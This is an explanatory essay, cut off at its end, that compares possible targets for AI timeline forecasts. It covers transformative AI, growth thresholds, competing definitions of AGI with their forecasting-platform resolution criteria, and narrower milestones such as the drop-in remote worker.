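# Should AI forecasts target "transformative AI", AGI or specific milestones?

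## What is "transformative AI", and why forecast it instead of AGI?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some future state, usually as a probability that it does so by a given year. Governments, companies and charitable foundations use these estimates to decide how soon to prepare, and for what. Each forecast has a *forecasting target*, which consists of the event whose date is being estimated and a test for whether it has happened. On forecasting platforms and in tournaments, organisers write the test down as *resolution criteria*, the conditions under which the question counts as settled. The headline figure is often a *median date*, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

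People who forecast advanced AI do not all have the same event in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the US research organisation RAND, separates three stages. *Capability* comes when a system that can do the work first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people use it widely, in ordinary products and workplaces. *Transformation* comes when productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably change. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation. So a researcher who expects human-level machines by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

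The established names for advanced AI, such as "human-level AI", describe its capabilities by comparison with people. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI about as able as people across most or all cognitive work, though there is no agreed definition. "Superintelligence" means AI far beyond people in nearly every field. "Transformative AI" (TAI) is instead defined by its effect on the world, however closely the system resembles a human mind.

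### A definition for a grantmaker

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what kind of AI the funder had in mind. His first definition was admittedly rough: AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. Because that left so much to judgement, he added a second. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

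- AI systems can do everything human scientists would need to do, with no human help, to develop some further technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its total wages, or both.
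- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

These conditions differ in whether they test what AI can do or how it has changed the world. The one about jobs and wages tests capability, so somebody could in principle check it before AI had replaced a single worker. The one about weapons and surveillance tests whether the transformation has happened. The one about AI scientists requires both, since the scientists qualify only once their invention has been credited with the transformation. Karnofsky wrote that neither of his two definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one.

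Transformative AI is defined by its impact because a funder choosing among causes wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. Open Philanthropy routinely asked about the most extreme scenarios, even unlikely ones, and Karnofsky measured "extreme" against the largest changes in recorded and unrecorded history. That test doesn't depend on whether a machine has human-like consciousness or emotions. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave much the same account to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She said the definition was meant to avoid arguments about whether the AI would be one program or many, and objections like "what if it can't love?"

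Karnofsky also meant the term to be broader than AGI. Any AGI or superintelligence would probably meet the condition about jobs, but an AI could be transformative without being either. For example, an AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, yet still be very bad at most of what people do. He wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because including them makes an early date more likely. There are many routes to TAI, and only some of them require engineers to reproduce most of what a brain does.

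Karnofsky used that second reason in his forecast. He put the chance of TAI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more and called this view moderately robust, though he was highly confident only of 1% or more. He relied partly on a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked leading researchers when there would be a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Because that target is mostly stricter than TAI, TAI should if anything arrive sooner. Karnofsky distrusted the survey because he thought respondents were answering off the cuff, and he leaned more on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The inference from a strict target to a loose one is still sound, but a forecast for a loose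 target doesn't show that a stricter one will be met as soon.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the change, taking it for the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The jump after the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other change on the chart, including those from the Black Death, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. He added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect an impact of that size to have happened by 2036, but thought there was a decent chance that AI would by then have more or less locked it in. The forecast could therefore be right even if no statistic for 2036 shows the change.

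### Why automating science looked like the likeliest route

By 2021, Karnofsky's main example of transformative AI was what he called PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA is a single AI system or a collection of systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

Karnofsky argued that new technology comes from minds having ideas, and the number of human minds grows slowly. Computers help, but they cannot do every step of having a new idea and turning it into more and better computers, so the number of people still limits progress. If AI could do the remaining steps, more ideas would produce more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and the number of people would no longer limit the process. The systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and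 edit their own "minds" to do better research. Karnofsky thought this might lead to AI far beyond human ability, but his argument required only systems as good as people at building more such systems.

PASTA doesn't depend on AGI, and Karnofsky said he wanted to get rid of some "unnecessary baggage" in that debate. A PASTA system need not be able to cook or comfort anyone. But it must cover *all* the human work in research, because a single step that still needs people would slow down everything after it. In a companion post from the same year, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated the chance of something PASTA-like enough to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

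### Turning the idea into a date

Defining transformative AI (TAI) by its impact gives a modeller nothing to measure in advance. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) addressed this problem with a method called "biological anchors". Cotra's working definition of TAI was software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of about twenty-five. As a proxy for that transformation, she used a single trained model, general enough that many copies of it, used everywhere, would bring about that growth. She then used the year in which someone could afford the computing power to train the model as a proxy for when it would arrive. She warned that her numbers were still changing and were not the funder's official view.

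Each substitution makes the question easier to answer but moves it further from transformative AI itself. The result is a date for the capability stage, or for a point slightly before it. Cotra acknowledged this to Filan, saying that the real date could be earlier if a set of specialised models did the job together, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data.

To estimate how much computing power TAI would need, Cotra began with a virtual worker, a program that could do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. She thought such a program would be sufficient for TAI, though not quite necessary, and it allowed a comparison with the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the computing power needed to match a brain. On his central estimate, each synapse fires about once a second and performs between one and ten floating-point operations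 (basic steps of arithmetic) each time, which comes to roughly 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person. She then multiplied by roughly a hundred because engineered designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as with cameras and eyes. This gave a model about ten times the size of the brain estimate.

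She estimated the computation needed to train a model of a given size by extrapolating from how training computation had grown with model size. Three versions of this calculation gave totals from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, had needed about 10^23. Three more anchors with other starting points extended the range in both directions, and the combined estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. After accounting for falling computing prices, better algorithms and rising budgets, she arrived at a median date of about 2050.

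The choice of target entered this calculation as that factor of ten, the discount for needing less than a full virtual worker. Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra expected effective computing power (raw computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate a factor of ten takes 1.8 years, so choosing TAI over a full virtual worker moved her date by only about two years, or somewhat more if larger models also need more training data.

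In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her top-ranked reason was that she had lowered the bar for TAI. She had been picturing a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If building an AI scientist would take ten more years at the current pace, AI systems that speed up AI research tenfold would cut that to one year. So the ten-year shift came partly from news about the technology and partly from a change in what she was forecasting.

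Alexander traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to one input. Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, but later data put the figure nearer 200%, and effective computing power grew about 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to growth of about 140,000-fold, compared with the roughly 600-fold she expected. When the analyst John Crox put corrected inputs into a successor model that Tom Davidson had built in 2023, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander describes this date and the two earlier ones as dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues also report Cotra's as a median for AGI. But Cotra had told Filan that her model was "not necessarily full blown AGI", so the target of her forecast changed as others reported it.

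### Growth as the test

Others continued to use world economic growth as the measure. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Coefficient Giving, 2021) reports Cotra's threshold as world output growing 20–30% a year. Davidson set his own threshold for "explosive growth" at 30%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest among domain experts and forecasters with strong track records, used a lower threshold of a year in which world output is 15% above that of any earlier year. Comparing output with the highest earlier year, rather than just the previous one, excludes rebounds from a slump.

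Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (roughly today's rate) | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 15% (the tournament) | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30% (Davidson) | 2.6 years | 14 times |

Economic theory gives some support to these thresholds. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models and found it a robust result that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, put at least a 10% chance on AI driving explosive growth this century, but at least 25% on an economy that by 2100 doubles only every 50 years or so.

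### Is it too vague?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, saw the breadth of the term "transformative AI" as both a strength and a weakness. They preferred it to "AGI", but found all four published definitions they collected ambiguous. One included the phrase "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what counts as radical. Even the comparison with the Industrial Revolution left them unsure what change would be comparable.

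To fix this, they split the term into three levels, all of which require practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative" AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. The scheme is tidy, but it uses "transformative AI" for a much smaller change than Karnofsky meant, so forecasters now have to say whose definition they are using.

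Growth figures show how vague the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is. On a common dating, the Industrial Revolution ran from about 1760 to 1840, and the world economy nearly tripled over those 80 years. Between 1940 and 2020 it grew about thirtyfold. If the test is how much the world changed, the computer age has arguably passed it already, and software had a large part in that. A natural reply, which I find convincing, is that the Industrial Revolution matters because it changed the *rate* of growth, whereas the decades since 1940 continued an existing trend. But that reply replaces the historical comparison with a growth threshold.

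A growth threshold can also miss a transformation caused by AI. Suppose AI systems gradually take over most decisions in government and business while the economy grows by 1% a year. After 150 years the economy would be about four and a half times larger and annual growth would never have come near 15%, but most people worried about AI would still say that what they feared had happened. Even if growth did reach 30%, economists might argue for years over how much of it was due to AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians disagree about whether any single technology, even the steam engine, caused the Industrial Revolution.

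PASTA is more concrete but still partly vague, because its definition does not specify how large the speed-up must be. Computers already do calculations and simulations that earlier scientists did by hand, and the share of research that machines do could rise from 90% to 99% over many years without an explosion in scientific progress. Karnofsky believes that full automation would cause one, but that prediction is not part of the definition.

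### Does the evidence come too late?

Even with a perfectly clear growth threshold, forecasters might not learn whether AI is transformative until long after the answer mattered. The usual precedent is electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments on both sides, lists regulation and shortages of other inputs among the factors that could affect whether more capable AI leads to faster growth.

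Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took the objection further in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that what matters to anyone trying to reduce the risks is the point of no return, after which they can no longer do much about the outcome. AI could bring that about before output accelerates at all. Karnofsky's third condition makes this easy to imagine, since a decisive lead in surveillance or weapons need not add anything to world output. One reviewer of Cotra's draft report called it the best thing ever written on AI timelines, but still wanted to use her method to date the point of no return instead of TAI. However, a point of no return is harder to observe than fast growth. People could pass it without knowing, and no forecasting platform could write resolution criteria for it.

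The growth figures for 2026 are consistent with AI being transformative or not. According to Sarma and colleagues, the evaluation group METR found in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new coding model as instrumental in creating itself. AI systems went well beyond both during the rest of the year. Yet world output still grows at around 3% a year, far below even the tournament's 15%. A sceptic can read this as evidence that AI is not transformative, and Kokotajlo's side can read it as the lag they warned about.

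One defense of the target is that the lag may be much shorter this time. Software spreads over the internet without anyone rebuilding a factory, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that capable systems might help with their own deployment. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them, and he takes ten years as a naive median for AI. That would be quick by historical standards, but a growth test would still lag the technology by about a decade.

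Another answer is that Open Philanthropy needed TAI forecasts to guide its funding, not to settle bets. Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that no metric for the "transformativeness of AI" rises each year and can be extrapolated to a date. He compared the task to forecasting when water will boil, when there are no bubbles yet but the temperature is rising and we know roughly how hot it has to get. But the funder's question was whether TAI had a serious chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, Cotra told Filan, Open Philanthropy could back specific research and expect today's institutions to matter. If TAI was at least 40 years off, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better. A loose target can support that kind of decision, because the choice would be the same whether TAI arrived in 2034 or 2038.

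The strongest reply to the complaint about lag is Cotra's definition. She forecast the arrival of a model that *would* transform the economy if people used it wherever that was profitable, so slow adoption does not delay the date she was forecasting. But this also means that growth statistics cannot confirm that such a model has arrived. Someone would have to test the system's capabilities.

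## Can AGI be defined tightly enough to forecast?

The main argument for forecasting AGI is that the term refers to an ability, so an examiner could in principle test a system for it as soon as it was built, long before any effect appeared in growth statistics. The leading companies also say they are building AGI. Karnofsky avoided the term because a system might transform the world without matching people in every area, but a forecaster who wants to predict when a capability will arrive will probably think of AGI first.

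People have meant different things by "AGI" from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work almost anywhere human intelligence is needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for the title of a book. There it meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve problems their builders had not foreseen.

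An AGI forecast is hard to grade if it doesn't define AGI. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions a year later, and Lee (2026) asks how he will grade this one in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). Lee contrasts the prediction with LEAP, a panel of experts and proven forecasters. LEAP requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026, the panel's median date was 2050. Nobody can say how much of the 23-year gap reflects disagreement about technology, because only LEAP defined AGI.

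### The two Metaculus questions

The best-known attempts to write AGI down as resolution criteria are on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its volunteers. Its easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, dates from January 2020. A single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test (judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person) of the standard once set for the Loebner Silver Prize.
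- It scores 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The stricter question, from August 2020, drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the same event, reproduces its conditions:

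- The system passes a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose it.
- Given a robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
- It averages 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every one.
- It solves 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.

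On the easier question, the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge seems to be the main obstacle. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That count is generous, because the criteria require one system to pass every test, and a company that trains on much of the web can hardly guarantee that its training data included fewer than ten SAT papers. Specialised programs mastered Montezuma's Revenge years ago. The question may still be open partly because developers have little reason to train a chatbot to play the game.

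On the stricter question, the model car and the long Turing test look like the main obstacles. However clever a commercial chatbot is, it can fail the Turing test by refusing a dangerous request that a person would laugh off. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked contained errors, so a system that knew virology perfectly could still score below the required 75% on that part of the exam. However, a "confident credible statement" from the developer that its system could meet all four conditions is enough to settle the question, as is a majority vote of a three-person committee.

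*Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, calls the stricter definition both too demanding and not demanding enough. Robotics lags behind other AI abilities, so an AI could do remote jobs or help with research and still fail the car test. But none of the four conditions tests long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

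The community medians have moved a long way in both directions:

| When Metaculus showed it | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Metaculus, early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

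In 2020 the median for the stricter question was about 50 years away. It is now back to the same month as in February 2025, but that month is only a little over three years away, down from five. The forecasters are still very unsure. In the July-to-October figures, the middle half of their probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A common complaint is that many of these forecasters never read the resolution criteria and instead predict when their own idea of AGI will arrive. The site offers some evidence for this. A third Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer in the July-to-October figures was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and far fewer people answered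 the third question. A careful forecaster could also believe that superintelligence will come before a robot that builds model cars. But the factors that users list as likely to move the stricter question's date include chip export controls, a war over Taiwan and AI safety legislation, and the list displayed in December doesn't mention robot hands or Turing tests.

### Levels instead of a finish line

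Google DeepMind researchers tried to avoid a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally, and should measure both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill, but need not require a body. A system should qualify if it is capable of the tasks, even if it hasn't been deployed. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life. Finally, the definition should mark stages of progress.

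The resulting grid has performance on one side and generality on the other:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
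| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Another scale describes autonomy, from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully independent agent. Morris and colleagues kept it separate from capability because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool, and the risks depend on that choice as well as on the system's ability.

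Under this scheme, ChatGPT was "emerging AGI" in 2023, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*. So "When will AGI arrive?" has no answer until the forecaster picks a level. Level 2 is closest to what most people had meant by the term. But even a forecast of "Level 2 by 2030" would be hard to settle because Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks, as *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* points out.

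Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, began to fill that gap in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, metacognition and social cognition. For each faculty, examiners would give the same private tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record the share of adults the AI beats. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles. The paper includes profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

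Legg, an author of both papers, defined "minimal AGI" on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He expected "full AGI", which could also match the most extraordinary human feats, to follow some years later. In 2011 he had put the mean of his forecast for human-level AGI at 2028. The ten-faculty profile offers a way to check his forecast. A system above the human median in all ten faculties would be a fair candidate for minimal AGI, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would be much closer to full AGI.

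### A score out of 100

The most precise definition so far comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose more than thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. The paper scores ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

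GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 in reasoning about new problems. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

No system can score 100% without memory storage, and scores on memory storage show no trend to extrapolate. The overall score's rise of thirty points in about two and a half years is therefore a poor basis for forecasting when it will reach 100%, though a straight line would put that around 2029.

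The total also depends on how one combines the ten marks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a plain average because it lets strengths in some abilities offset a severe weakness in another, whereas human abilities depend on one another and such a weakness usually impairs the whole. It instead uses a generalised mean, which raises each mark to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values penalise weak spots more. GPT-5's 57% becomes about 49% at *p* = ½, and zero at *p* = 0, the geometric mean, because of the missing memory. A score of 100% requires the same thing under every version, so the choice of *p* affects how far away AGI appears, and any forecast that extrapolates the score, but doesn't change the event being forecast.

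*A Definition of AGI* leaves other choices to the examiner. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that examiners must decide how to adapt human tests to machines and what memory aids to allow, and that the definition does not settle whether an AI that performs only when prompted qualifies. Two careful examiners could therefore give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a score of 100% would not directly predict how many jobs machines could take over.

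*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools. This is a good argument against using the phrase alone, but a forecaster can answer it by specifying which people are meant. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, Morris and colleagues skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues a sample with secondary schooling, and LEAP the top tenth of experts. Specifying a group makes the target clearer, but these four groups set different targets.

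### When money depends on the word

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, which could have denied Microsoft access to the most valuable models. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits depend on popularity and price as well as capability, so a very capable AI could fail that test while a less capable one passed.

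OpenAI and Microsoft have since made their multibillion-dollar agreement depend less on a definition of AGI and more on fixed dates. Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification by the panel would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal again, so that these payments run until 2030 regardless of what the technology achieves, up to a total cap.

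Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the term just as loosely. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". A month later he called it a weakly defined term and said it generally meant a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, a lower bar than the charter's. In August he told CNBC it was "not a super useful term". A forecast of when OpenAI will *announce* AGI therefore depends partly on how Altman will define it.

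The charter's exact wording did not prevent a dispute over a publicly available model. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She pointed out that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Cotra's view fits the charter's text better, since beating experts at many single tasks is far from doing most paid work autonomously. But the charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether physical work counts. If physical work doesn't count, a model without a body can look much closer to AGI.

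Cotra did not think the label was worth much argument. She proposed forecasting a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems, chips, robots and power plants that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. In January 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find that view crazy. She saw this as a reason to use the target, because it reveals a disagreement that the term "AGI" hides.

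Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term for a similar reason. In an essay of October 2024 he called it imprecise and burdened with science-fiction baggage, and wrote "powerful AI" instead. He listed what he meant:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use every interface available to a person working remotely.
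- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, records that Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined powerful AI with a list of capabilities, which is more useful to a forecaster than the word "AGI" because one can check each capability separately and see which are missing. The first, matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, is still hard to test because somebody has to decide which disciplines are relevant and what "most" means. It resembles top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which must equal the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

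### Is general intelligence a coherent idea?

Some critics think no definition of AGI can work. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is one of the greatest chess players in history, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. They would say he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

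This means a definition of AGI can fail in two ways. If it requires skill at *every* computable task, no system with finite resources can meet it. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does best on every problem. A definition that requires only what humans can do can be met, but then it isn't general and the name contradicts itself. They also object that definitions based on performance, such as OpenAI's, would require an ever-growing set of tests.

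Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They are right about real people, but forecasters can still meaningfully ask when AI will match the range of things people can do, even if that range is narrow and "general" is a poor name for it.

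Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the name matters, because it sets the goal of a whole field and may lead it to imitate humans. That is a reason for engineers to choose another goal, but it doesn't make the arrival of the old one impossible to forecast. Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. That is an advantage over testing a fixed list of skills, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important.

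The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a 2024 essay in *Science* that talk of AGI tends to treat intelligence as a quantity that a machine can have more and more of, separate from any body or culture. Many researchers who study human and animal minds instead see it as a set of abilities adapted to a particular way of life. The two Google DeepMind papers partly address this objection by testing only what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and by reporting results on several dimensions. But if Mitchell is right, success on a set of human tests may be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because in people the tested abilities come with others that the tests do not measure.

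In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AGI can be built, its arrival would not matter much as an event. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which visibly worked on the first test and changed military power at once. In their view, no capability threshold would have such sudden effects, because businesses need years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. If a company announced that it had reached AGI, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act differently the next day. If AGI is instead defined by its economic effects, people will recognise it only in retrospect, which is also a problem with growth thresholds.

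Cotra writes in her newsletter that she doubts obstacles to adoption would delay widespread use of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Her reasons are that AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, face little consumer regulation, and can buy or build any part of the supply chain that moves too slowly. If she is right, the ability to automate AI development could have large effects soon after it appeared, even if hospitals and schools took decades to adapt. That ability is also a much narrower thing to forecast than AGI.

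## Do narrower milestones make better targets?

Forecasters who find AGI too vague can instead ask when AI will do one kind of work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized one such target, the "drop-in remote worker", in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. This is an AI agent that a company can onboard like a new hire. It messages colleagues, uses the firm's ordinary software, and can work on its own for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner expected something much like it by about 2027.

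"Drop-in" matters because a company could use such a worker without first reorganising its work. Weaker systems also save labour, but only after that reorganisation, which Aschenbrenner thought might take longer than inventing the drop-in worker. If so, businesses would skip the weaker systems and feel the effects all at once. Because the target includes ease of adoption, deployment should follow soon after the capability is reached.

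Researchers at Epoch AI have also used remote work this way. Matthew Barnett estimated in 2025 that people could do roughly a third of the tasks in the US economy remotely. Automating those tasks might increase output twofold to tenfold, depending on how easily remote work can replace work on site. His colleague Ege Erdil's median date for AI that can do all remote work was about 2045, nearly two decades after Aschenbrenner's. Epoch has also tested current models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

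The "drop-in remote worker" target leaves out physical work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of US wages, could be done entirely from home, and the share of jobs is lower in poorer countries. So even a perfect drop-in remote worker would not meet Karnofsky's jobs condition, which requires AI to cover most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.

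### Why forecasters watch AI research

AI research is a small part of remote work, but automating it could make every other milestone arrive sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which this automation compresses many years of progress into months.

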